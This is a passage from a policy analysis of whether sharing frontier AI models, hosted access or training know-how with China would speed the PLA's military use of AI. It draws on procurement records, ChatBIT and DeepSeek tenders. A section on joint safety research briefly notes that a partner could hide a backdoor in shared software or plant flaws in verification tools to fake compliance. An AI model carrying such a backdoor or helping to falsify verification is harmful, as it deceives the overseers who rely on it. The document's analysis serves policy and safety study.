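Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the slow early period could last until around the 2050s. They warn against mistaking rapid progress in a technology for rapid adoption by armed forces. The PLA's plans are also long-term. According to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, its most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American military capabilities by mid-century, and it considers integrating AI into its operations central to achieving that.

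The theory is reassuring about China only if China's civilian base is weak. Ding has argued that it is weaker than most people think, because China is worse at spreading technology through its economy than at inventing it. In the interview with Schneider, he put less weight on star researchers than on large numbers of average engineers who can adapt an existing model to a particular job. American universities trained many such engineers for the computer age. Japan did not, and Ding and Dafoe calculate that the American rate of computer use was nearly double Japan's in the early 2000s.

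But the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes AI spreading rapidly through China's commercial sector. It also describes university researchers with PLA links using DeepSeek's models to build "military LLMs", which take in several kinds of intelligence and write assessments and warnings for commanders. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* likewise counts a robust civilian AI industry among the PLA's advantages. If these accounts are right, China looks more like Britain than Russia, and the theory becomes a reason for concern, because a country with many capable engineers, and with firms that already work for its army, would convert shared AI fastest.

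### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion from the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. To copy such a machine, a country needs absorptive capacity, the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects that let it use a foreign design. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to produce them.

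The first of two attempts at imitation is Germany's effort to match Dreadnought, a British battleship commissioned in 1906 that made earlier battleships obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design. It still matched the ship within three to five years. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shots and 2.3 percent of German shots hit their targets.

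China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more help. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. It also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft and spent about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015. The resulting fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 with stopgap engines, and Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior to the American F-22 after 20 years of effort. The F-22 had also taken about 20 years, so copying saved China little time.

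Even the original maker can lose the ability to build something. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and by 2017 the estimated cost of restarting production was $10 billion.

The argument is stated more strongly than some of its evidence supports. The evidence covers two cases, relies partly on anonymous sources for the J-20's faults, and stops in 2018. Gilli and Gilli put China's cost saving at 14 to 20 percent per aircraft, but the prices they quote, $100 to $120 million against $143 million, imply 16 to 30 percent. The theory also fits some weapons much better than others. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded, partly because reliable drones were harder to develop than people admitted. Both sides in Ukraine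 have since used cheap drones on a huge scale. Weapons that people can assemble from commercial parts spread much more easily than stealth fighters.

A file of AI model weights is already a finished product, unlike a stolen blueprint, from which the recipient still has to build an aircraft. But conversion is still difficult when the recipient has to build the model into a complicated system. Gilli and Gilli expected countries to need heavy investment and years of trial and error to build AI into their weapon systems. Their argument therefore applies much more to a missile or an autonomous aircraft than to a program that translates documents.

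### Tacit knowledge

The other obstacle Gilli and Gilli identify is tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice. A worker with 30 years in manufacturing may know that one design will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. In a large project, this knowledge is spread across the organization. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so one who defected could take only a fraction of what the group knew.

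Frontier training know-how is only partly tacit. As Toner noted, some of it fits into a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that it can leak through a glimpse of a screen and that model weights can reveal some of it. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a recipient that learned a year's worth of such methods could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power.

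The need for tacit knowledge is a better defense against theft than against a partnership. Gilli and Gilli cite research showing that people pass on tacit knowledge best face to face. If American and Chinese engineers ran a large training run together in a joint laboratory, they would have that contact every day, and the Chinese team would learn things it couldn't get from stolen files.

Still, working together does not guarantee success. Japan collaborated with the United States on weapons for decades, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C and cost at least twice as much. Russian specialists taught Chinese workers to assemble the Su-27 fighter, yet the engines in China's own version reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours at one point, compared with every 400 for the Su-27. These cases are reasons not to assume that a partner absorbs everything it sees. They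 are weaker evidence about AI, because an engineer can test a training method on a small model within days, much faster than building an aircraft engine.

### What holds back Chinese military AI

Chinese military experts have written about the PLA's difficulties with AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. Data was one of the main complaints. Writers from a naval academy said that the PLA kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others complained that the PLA's services had trouble sharing data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data, and exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting.

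The authors also doubted that commanders would trust systems that could not explain their recommendations. They worried about weak testing and standards, low-quality sensors, and communications links that could not carry enough data. Many thought China was behind the United States.

These articles are useful as history, but some of the writers had no access to secret programs, and censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. The articles also predate the current generation of models. Complaints that AI could handle only narrow tasks and could not reason were fair in 2021 but no longer hold. Bresnick also notes that the American military appears to share several of the problems, including doubts about trust and network security. If these problems slow both sides equally, they do not change which side gains more.

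More recent work has concentrated on politics and organization. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns that the Chinese Communist Party's political filtering of intelligence may leave the PLA's AI systems working from censored or incomplete information, which could lead China to overestimate its own strength. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, doubts that the PLA has enough technical staff and suggests that its centralized decision-making may limit how much it benefits from AI that advises commanders. These mechanisms are plausible but largely unmeasured. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, describes wide disagreement among specialists, with those at one end believing the PLA cannot overcome its cultural and organizational problems.

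Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based* describes an incident that shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. A PLA unit was testing an uncrewed mine-clearing system on ground full of trenches and barbed wire, and the test was going badly. The manufacturer's technician took a deputy brigade commander aside and asked him to "ease up". The request could equally suggest that suppliers expect easy tests or that the PLA has begun to set hard ones.

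A shared model would help with only some of these problems. It could sort messy records or explain its recommendations more clearly than older software, but it could not give the PLA experience of war, better sonar, or uncensored intelligence.

### When slow fielding protects the giver

A recipient's slowness does not by itself make sharing safe, because sharing can still bring deployment forward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs 9 months to build an equally capable model on its own, and 24 months to field a military system that uses such a model. If none of the fielding work can start without the model, the rival fields the system in month 24 with sharing and in month 33 without it, so sharing brings deployment forward by the full 9 months.

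If all the fielding work can proceed without the model, because it consists of cleaning data, laying cables and retraining staff, sharing does not bring deployment forward. The rival starts at once whether or not the model is shared, has its own model by month 9, and finishes in month 24. If only 4 months of the work can proceed without the model, then without sharing the rival completes that part while it waits, has 20 months of work left when its own model is ready, and finishes in month 29. Sharing would bring deployment forward by 5 months.

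| Fielding work that can proceed without the model | Deployment with sharing | Deployment without sharing | Time gained by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 33 | 9 months |
| 4 months | Month 24 | Month 29 | 5 months |
| 9 months or more | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |

The 24-month fielding time does not affect the last column. If fielding took 60 months and had to wait for the model, the rival would finish in month 60 instead of month 69, which is still a gain of 9 months. So slowness alone does not make sharing safe. The gain depends on how long the rival would otherwise wait for a model and how much it could get done in the meantime. A less advanced recipient may even gain more time than an advanced one. If a country would need 5 years to match the model and 10 to field it, sharing could bring deployment forward by up to 5 years, though the giver would still have a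 decade to prepare.

Slow fielding also helps a giver that plans to cut off hosted access less than one might hope. Suppose the fielding work has to wait for a model, and the giver closes the account in month 6. If the rival can carry its work over to a model of its own, it loses the 3 months until that model is ready and finishes in month 27, 6 months earlier than it would have without sharing. A cutoff in month 9 or later would not delay the rival, because it would no longer need the giver's model, even though in month 9 its system would still be 15 months from deployment.

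China can probably do much of the work without an American model. The PLA can digitize records, improve sensors and write testing standards now, and it can build its first systems around Chinese models and swap in better ones later. This suggests that sharing one finished model would speed up Chinese deployment by less time than China lags in building models. The exception would be a system that depends on an ability Chinese models lack, since the PLA could hardly begin to test it with those models.

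### Agents that do part of the work

Ding and Dafoe named autonomy as one way some AI systems differ from electricity. The difference matters more now that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can write a program, run it and fix its errors. Unlike a dynamo, which could not wire a ship, an agent can write much of the software that connects it to an army's other systems. Gilli and Gilli's 2019 claim that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition has held up less well than the rest of their article.

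How AI agents affect the electricity analogy depends on what caused each delay. Agents help most with delays caused by a shortage of skilled people. An army that can't match private-sector salaries for programmers could have agents do some of the programming, and a country with few engineers of average skill would benefit most. That weakens Ding and Dafoe's claim that the recipient's civilian base decides the outcome, because the transfer itself would supply part of that base.

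AI can relieve only some of a military's data shortages. Agents can turn paper records into databases, but they can't recover what nobody recorded. The National Bureau of Asian Research notes that better AI simulations could train PLA forces that lack combat experience and produce data for a future "command brain". However, simulated battles contain their designers' assumptions, so running more of them won't correct a mistaken idea of how the enemy fights.

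Agents also can't speed up sea trials or manufacture sensors by writing code, and they may make officers more resistant to adopting them. The American captains who disliked radio feared for their authority, and an agent that drafts battle plans threatens that authority more directly. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that the PLA's official newspaper has reassured readers for years that machines may sort data and draft options but won't replace commanders. Lim thinks that promise may no longer hold. Political pressure could also push the PLA toward adoption. According to a summary from the Royal Australian Air Force, China increasingly relies on AI to compensate for command structures weakened by purges, while political pressure distorts the data that AI depends on. The PLA might therefore adopt agents quickly but use them badly.

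Conversion also depends on whether a rival gets the model's weights or only hosted access. Much of the adaptation happens on closed military networks, where the rival would not let a foreign company's hosted agent read its files. It could use hosted agents for ordinary programming outside those networks, but it would need the weights to use an agent inside them.

In the earlier illustration, sharing gained the rival nothing when all 24 months of work could proceed without the shared model. If the shared model is an agent that doubles the speed of this work, the rival finishes in 12 months with sharing. Without sharing, it works unaided for 9 months, then uses its own equally good agent to do the remaining 15 months of work in 7.5, and finishes after 16.5 months. Sharing therefore brings deployment forward by 4.5 months. If the rival already had weaker agents that made the work one and a half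 times as fast, the gain would fall to 2.25 months.

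## The case that sharing can be kept civilian

On a third view, some AI technologies are easier to convert to military use than others. An army could do very little with a method for counting the chips in a data center, but far more with the weights of a frontier model. A giver that chooses carefully what to share, and on what terms, might therefore keep most of the rival's gain civilian.

Safety and verification methods give a recipient the least to redirect to military use, followed by finished services, hosted access, older or narrower models, the weights of a current frontier model, and training know-how, which gives the most. This ranking is a rule of thumb, and the order of some options depends on how advanced the recipient already is.

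### Safety and verification methods

Methods for making AI safer, or for checking what another country is doing with it, are the first candidates for sharing because most have few other uses. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides stood to gain from avoiding an accident, and the early links were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

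Bucknall and colleagues judge joint safety research by four risks. The research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They find the least risk in research on verification and on shared protocols.

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, so it need not reveal how to build a better model. Similarly, members of the Open Skies Treaty fly over each other's territory using only sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors might still learn about a data center's security, and a partner might plant a flaw in the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. Protocols, such as a common definition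 of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Their main risk is that governments bend the standards to favor their own firms.

Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure and joint evaluations harder cases. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train military systems. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities need techniques that draw out a model's full ability, and those techniques also make the model more useful. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helps in testing, but it also improved performance on many ordinary tasks. Rivals could avoid much of this problem by testing for bias or falsehood instead of hacking skill. Bucknall and colleagues base these judgments on reasoning, not measurement, and do not rule out work in either area.

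RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is warier of technical work. A test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks can also help train that ability. Research into models' inner workings has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips. Armed forces are also more willing to use a system if it is more reliable. American officials withheld permissive action links from Pakistan partly because they feared it would then keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. Research that made models better at explaining their recommendations could likewise remove one of the PLA's reasons for distrusting them.

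RAND therefore prefers to start with non-technical subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where the United States might also learn from China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would start with how to test models for extreme risks, which is closer to what worries Bucknall and colleagues. The two positions are compatible if governments discuss how to organize tests but do not share their best techniques.

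*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the start of an official dialogue between the two governments in September. In November, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and acknowledges that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others. Neither dialogue nor verification requires handing over a model. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety in China even if it shares no frontier models.

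### From finished services to training know-how

The recipient of a finished service gets results but cannot steer the model. A hospital might send in chest scans and get back diagnoses. The hospital's government could pass the diagnoses to its army, but it could not use the service to plan an air raid. Such arrangements already exist outside AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reports that the United States shares space surveillance data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

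Hosted access ranks higher because the recipient can ask for anything the model can do by exchanging messages and put it to military use, unless the provider refuses. Hosted access still ranks below transferring files because the provider can monitor the account and close it.

The next option is to share older or narrower models. The recipient keeps the file, so the giver loses control of it, but the model can do less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, beneficial applications. Dennis and colleagues expect narrow applications in health care and farming to raise fewer concerns about military use than general-purpose systems. But militaries can still use narrow models, as they have with image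 recognition on drone footage.

How much an old model adds depends on what the recipient already has. If Chinese labs are about seven months behind, as Just Security estimated, a year-old American model would give China almost nothing new. Sharing it would then be safer than selling hosted access to the latest one, although China would have little reason to offer anything in return. The same model could give a country with no AI industry a large military gain.

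The weights of a current frontier model rank higher still, because sharing them hands over the latest capabilities and gives up control of how they are used. Training know-how ranks highest because it also helps with every later model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes an illustrative scenario in which a follower six months behind the leader initially owes 81 percent of its progress to methods spreading from the leader, and the rest to its own research. The figure follows from the scenario's assumptions and is not an estimate for any real country. If the true share is anywhere near that, a leader that teaches its methods gives away much more than one that sells products made with them.

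Cash does not fit on this scale, because a payment reveals no technology but the recipient can spend it on artillery shells. Dennis and colleagues include a share of AI profits among the benefits a leading state could offer, and note that recipients can use money more flexibly than computing power or model access.

### Schemes that trade access for restraint

The best-known proposal of this kind, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), is modeled loosely on the nuclear bargain in which states accept limits on weapons and get help with civilian energy. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models from countries that refused to join. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. The threat has some force because the United States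 and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the AI chip supply chain.

Members could choose among benefits such as subsidized access to models, reserved computing power for running them, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received. This is a reason to prefer the lower end of the ranking, where a departing state would have less to keep.

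O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. The core members would be democracies, but he expects the scheme to be much weaker without China if China builds its own chip industry. He also thinks it would work best if private firms did most frontier development, because governments may regulate their own AI projects less strictly than other people's. When the other country is a military rival, its government's projects matter most.

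Later plans also used chips as leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring advanced chip imports by any state without a certified system for regulating frontier AI. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule came closest to putting graded access into practice. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule covered chips and the storage of advanced weights, and sorted countries into close allies with almost no restrictions, a large middle group, and arms-embargoed states such as China and Russia. The Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was to take effect, according to NIPP (2026), an American defense policy institute. In December 2025 the United States launched a supply-chain grouping under the Pax Silica Declaration, which The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* describes as an agreement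 on economic security. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that July, whose aims include technology sharing.

The Diffusion Rule put China in its most restricted group, and the new grouping was formed to compete with China, so neither tests whether a rival given access would keep a promise to use it only for civilian purposes. Dennis and colleagues consider a case in which the United States gains an extremely dominant position in AI and offers a competitor state benefits, on restricted terms, to reassure it that its basic interests are safe. They expect this to be harder, both politically and for security, than sharing with anyone else.

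They also point out that a state that depends on foreign AI is open to blackmail, because the supplier can threaten to switch it off. The power to withdraw hosted access protects the supplier but also gives a rival a good reason to refuse the offer or keep a domestic alternative running.

### When a promise of civilian use is credible

A rival's promise can hold even if the rival is dishonest, provided the giver is likely enough to notice diversion and respond to it, and the resulting loss exceeds what diversion gains. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a similar argument about safety pacts: each side needs confidence that the other is constrained, which is possible without trust.

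Suppose, using invented numbers, that hosted access is worth 10 a year to the recipient for five years, or 50 in total, and that diverting it to military use at the start brings a one-time gain of 25. If the chance of detection and cut-off is 60 percent, the expected loss from diversion is 30, so the recipient complies. If the chance is 40 percent, the expected loss is 20, so it diverts. The break-even chance is 50 percent.

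The giver has to act on what it finds. If it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a violation and cuts off access in three out of four cases it detects, the chance of a cut-off is 60 percent. If it acts in only half of them, the chance falls to 40 percent. A giver that earns a lot from the account, or wants to avoid a diplomatic quarrel, might well let some violations pass.

The calculation also changes as the agreement runs down, because the recipient has less left to lose:

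| Years of access left | Value still at stake | Chance of cut-off needed to deter diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | above 50% |
| 4 | 40 | above 62.5% |
| 3 | 30 | above 83.3% |
| 2 | 20 | no chance is high enough |
| 1 | 10 | no chance is high enough |

If diversion still yields 25 a year later, the recipient that complied at 60 percent will divert at the start of the second year, because its expected loss will have fallen to 24. The parties can avoid this problem by extending the agreement every year so that it always has five years left to run. But extensions don't help if the recipient expects a war, because it then expects to lose its access anyway. The threat of a cut-off therefore does little to deter diversion when diversion is most valuable.

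The recipient's loss also depends on its alternatives. If it could replace the service with a domestic one worth 6 a year, it would lose only 4 a year, or 20 over five years, and even the certainty of being caught would not deter it. The threat is therefore weakest against a close competitor and would work much better against a small state with no frontier models of its own, provided no other supplier stepped in. Getting caught might also damage a state's reputation, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain.

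Once the giver has shared the weights, it can withhold only later releases. Suppose each year's new releases are worth 3 more to the recipient than the copy it already has. The most it can lose over five years is 15, which is less than it gains by diverting, so it diverts even if it is sure to be caught. If the chance of detection and cut-off is 40 percent, the releases would have to be worth more than 12.5 a year to deter it, which is more than the whole hosted service was worth. The chance may be lower than 40 percent for a model running on a closed network.

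Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. Gan models an agreement to pause frontier development and finds that it can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the main example, cooperation lasts until month 18.9, because growing computing power lets a cheater catch up faster as the pause goes on. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The same condition applies to sharing. If the giver gains 5 from sharing but must spend 6 on monitoring to make the recipient's promise credible, it should not share, even though the promise would be credible. Gan's costs also leave out the secrets that inspections might reveal, so the real limit is probably tighter.

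### Resources freed for military work

A rival could keep every promise about how it uses shared AI and still gain militarily. If the shared AI does its hospitals' paperwork, the rival can move its own chips and engineers to military projects. Inspecting the shared service would reveal no violation.

AI makes such a switch easier than most trade does. Importing wheat also frees resources, but an army has little immediate use for farmers and fields. Gan points out that AI labs serve customers and do research on the same chips, so a lab with fewer customers to serve can use more of its chips for research the same day. This partly reverses the ranking, because hosted services are among the hardest things to divert but run on the giver's chips, and so free the most computing power for the recipient. A recipient of weights doesn't have to train a model but still has to run it on its own chips.

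The size of the effect depends on what the recipient would have done otherwise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival has 100 units of computing power, uses 60 for civilian services, and divides the other 40 between research and military work. Foreign services do work that would take the rival 30 units. If the rival had been doing all of that work itself and moves all the freed units to research and military work, the total for those uses rises from 40 to 70. But if two-thirds of the work is new, such as diagnosis in clinics that had no specialist, the rival frees only 10 units. If it keeps the same 60/40 split for those, the total rises to 44.

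Supporters of sharing reply that the recipient may also invest less in its own AI. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a state confident of receiving benefits could do better by cutting its AI investment than by entering a risky race. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wants the United States to offer useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. In China, sharing could also weaken the commercial labs whose models the PLA uses, since they would lose customers to the foreign service.

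That reply is more convincing for countries that have not yet built a frontier industry. China already has one, and fear of being cut off gives it a reason to keep funding that industry. Dennis and colleagues also cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap and tempts a lagging state into a race it would otherwise avoid. The giver has more control over the first part of the calculation. It can offer services the rival would otherwise go without, which free up very little of the rival's own resources, and avoid services that would take over work the rival's data centers already do.

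## Evidence on intelligence, targeting and weapons

Chinese military researchers publish articles about the AI tools they build, and the PLA advertises for suppliers on a public website. Both give a rough idea of how much work it takes to turn a general-purpose model into a military tool. A handful of researchers has been enough to build tools that read and write text. Weapons need many parts besides the model, and at least one of those is usually harder to get.

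### ChatBIT and the early use of Llama

The best-known early case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions and open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material). *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes how researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences built it on Llama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights that Meta introduced in February 2023. The ChatBIT paper, which has six authors, appeared in a Chinese journal in March 2024. The work and its publication therefore took at most 13 months from Llama's release.

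Llama's training text contained little military material and too little Chinese, so Chinese researchers fine-tuned it on specialized text. Many used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A model stores its weights in large tables. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA instead trains two narrow tables, say 5,000 by 8 and 8 by 5,000, and adds their product to the large one. Together, the narrow tables hold 80,000 weights, 0.32 percent of the original number, so fine-tuning takes even fewer computing resources.

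ChatBIT's makers compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had also built on Llama-13B. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. These are weak tests for intelligence work. If the reference is "the ship left port at dawn" and the model answers "the ship left port at dusk", five of the six words match but the departure time is wrong. In another comparison, ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory accurately and Vicuna did not. The makers concluded that ChatBIT was ready for answering military questions, analyzing situations and supporting operations. But a chatbot trained on military text ought to beat a general one on military questions. The comparisons show that the fine-tuning worked, but they don't show whether an intelligence officer would do better work with ChatBIT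 than without it.

Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker, tested Llama 2 on jamming enemy radar in air combat. Llama set the overall jamming strategy, and a separate program, trained by trial and reward, made the moment-to-moment adjustments. According to Cheung, the combination raised the reward score in simulation by about 25 to 31 percent. This is a measured effect, but the simulation's designers decide what earns a reward, so a higher score does not imply an equal increase in the number of aircraft that would survive combat.

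Llama-13B is now several generations old. Its license prohibited military use but evidently didn't prevent it. The episode showed that a military laboratory can obtain published weights without the developer's help, and that a small team can then specialize the model.

### DeepSeek in the tenders of 2025

In 2025 the PLA began asking for DeepSeek's models by name. A Reuters review, carried by the Taipei Times that October, found a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's rival Qwen models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of such procurement documents over six months. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even 100 DeepSeek notices would be one in 45,000. The notices are evidence that the PLA is interested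 in DeepSeek, but not that it has reorganized around a language model.

Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, which fits a wider pattern. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found that close to three-quarters of the 338 entities that won AI-related PLA contracts were nontraditional vendors with no reported state ownership. One of the larger winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, supplies computers built mainly around Huawei's chips. The PLA can thus buy much of the work of converting AI to military use from firms that do similar work for banks and ministries. This supports the fear that China's civilian base makes conversion easier, though contract awards don't show whether the firms delivered anything useful.

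Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system using DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The reported speed works out to 4.8 milliseconds per scenario, far too little time for a large language model to reason through them one by one, so ordinary simulation software probably did most of the assessment. The human estimate is also odd, because it gives planners about 17 seconds per scenario, and military staffs do not plan battles by reviewing 10,000 versions that quickly.

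Cheung and Lau report that specialists at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They thought DeepSeek's V3 was better suited, but it reasoned less well and sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. (The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the specialists may have had a reduced version in mind.) Defense research institutes also found erratic response times, results they could not reliably reproduce on a strained network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

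Size matters because a drone has to carry its computer. Each weight takes up memory, and engineers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, usually at some cost in quality. The table gives the memory for the weights alone:

| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits per weight | Memory at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |
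| A 70-billion-weight model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |

An Nvidia H100, a chip made for data centers, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A small drone might carry the first model in compressed form but could not carry the last. A headquarters doesn't have this size limit, which is one reason to expect conversion there first.

More recent notices concern headquarters and offices. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint investigation with the House Select Committee on China. The investigation cites an October 2024 notice for running models from the Chinese developer Zhipu on a military office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A January 2026 notice covered servers for a command system that would work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May 2026 the PLA asked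 for comments on a project in which four Chinese model families would help write software and build agents, entirely on an internal network without internet access. Another notice, for a cyber training range, belongs with the evidence on cyber operations. The committees identified no live operation that used DeepSeek.

The report also assessed, with moderate confidence, that there was a channel between Zhipu and a PLA cyber intelligence unit, because people associated with the unit had visited the company's headquarters several times. It did not describe what they discussed.

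The condition about internal networks suggests that the PLA would want a foreign partner to hand over model weights for it to keep. By 2026 the PLA also had four domestic model families to choose from, whereas the ChatBIT team had started from an American one. A shared American model would therefore help only to the extent that it was better than the best domestic model.

### What procurement records can show

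The broadest study of PLA tenders is CSET's "wish list" report, for which Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They then focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. The PLA wanted software to translate Ukrainian documents, predict political unrest, recognize the voices of foreign leaders, and generate and detect deepfakes. In one request, it sought a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles.

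The American military divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, determining its position and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. These steps mainly involve interpreting sensor data. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, which is unsurprising because the PLA would be unlikely to advertise for them publicly.

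Most requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was experimenting and perhaps expected many projects to fail. The deadlines also suggest that PLA buyers think a company can adapt existing AI to a narrow military job within half a year. That is far less than the decades Ding and Dafoe expected armed forces to need, but the PLA may never use a prototype that a company finishes in six months.

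A tender shows that somebody in the PLA wanted something and was prepared to pay for it. It doesn't show whether a supplier delivered it, whether it worked, or whether any unit adopted it, and CSET had no information on the performance of these systems. Nobody outside the PLA knows how often requests lead to systems in regular use, but suppose, with invented rates, that 80 of every 100 requests led to a contract, half of those contracts produced a working system, and a quarter of the working systems entered regular use. Only 10 of the 100 requests would then have put a system into regular use.

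The numbers in tenders are also easy to mistake for measured results. In one request, the buyer asked for cameras that could identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97 percent accuracy. That figure was a requirement that no one had yet tested.

The count of 9,000 could mislead in either direction. It leaves out secret projects, which may be the most advanced. It is also based on a broad definition of "AI-related" that includes data collection and hardware such as autonomous vehicles, so only some of the requests involve anything like a frontier model.

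McFaul and Bresnick, writing in April 2026, looked more closely at language models. In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for DeepSeek to help command a group of uncrewed vehicles, and a third was for its use in propaganda and "psychological attack". The first request is close to what a law firm or an airline might order, so military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use where conversion is easiest.

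Intelligence services can also use AI to weaken a rival's intelligence without improving their own. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) warned that Chinese counterintelligence might use generative AI to plant convincing false material for Western analysts to find. A model can generate such material without access to secret data.

McFaul and Bresnick announced a fuller study of the PLA's purchases of language models. It was not among CSET's newest reports in early October 2026, so the individual examples are still the best public evidence from that research.

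### Requests for American chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China doesn't need them to build its military. If he is right, chip controls do little to limit what the PLA can do with shared weights.

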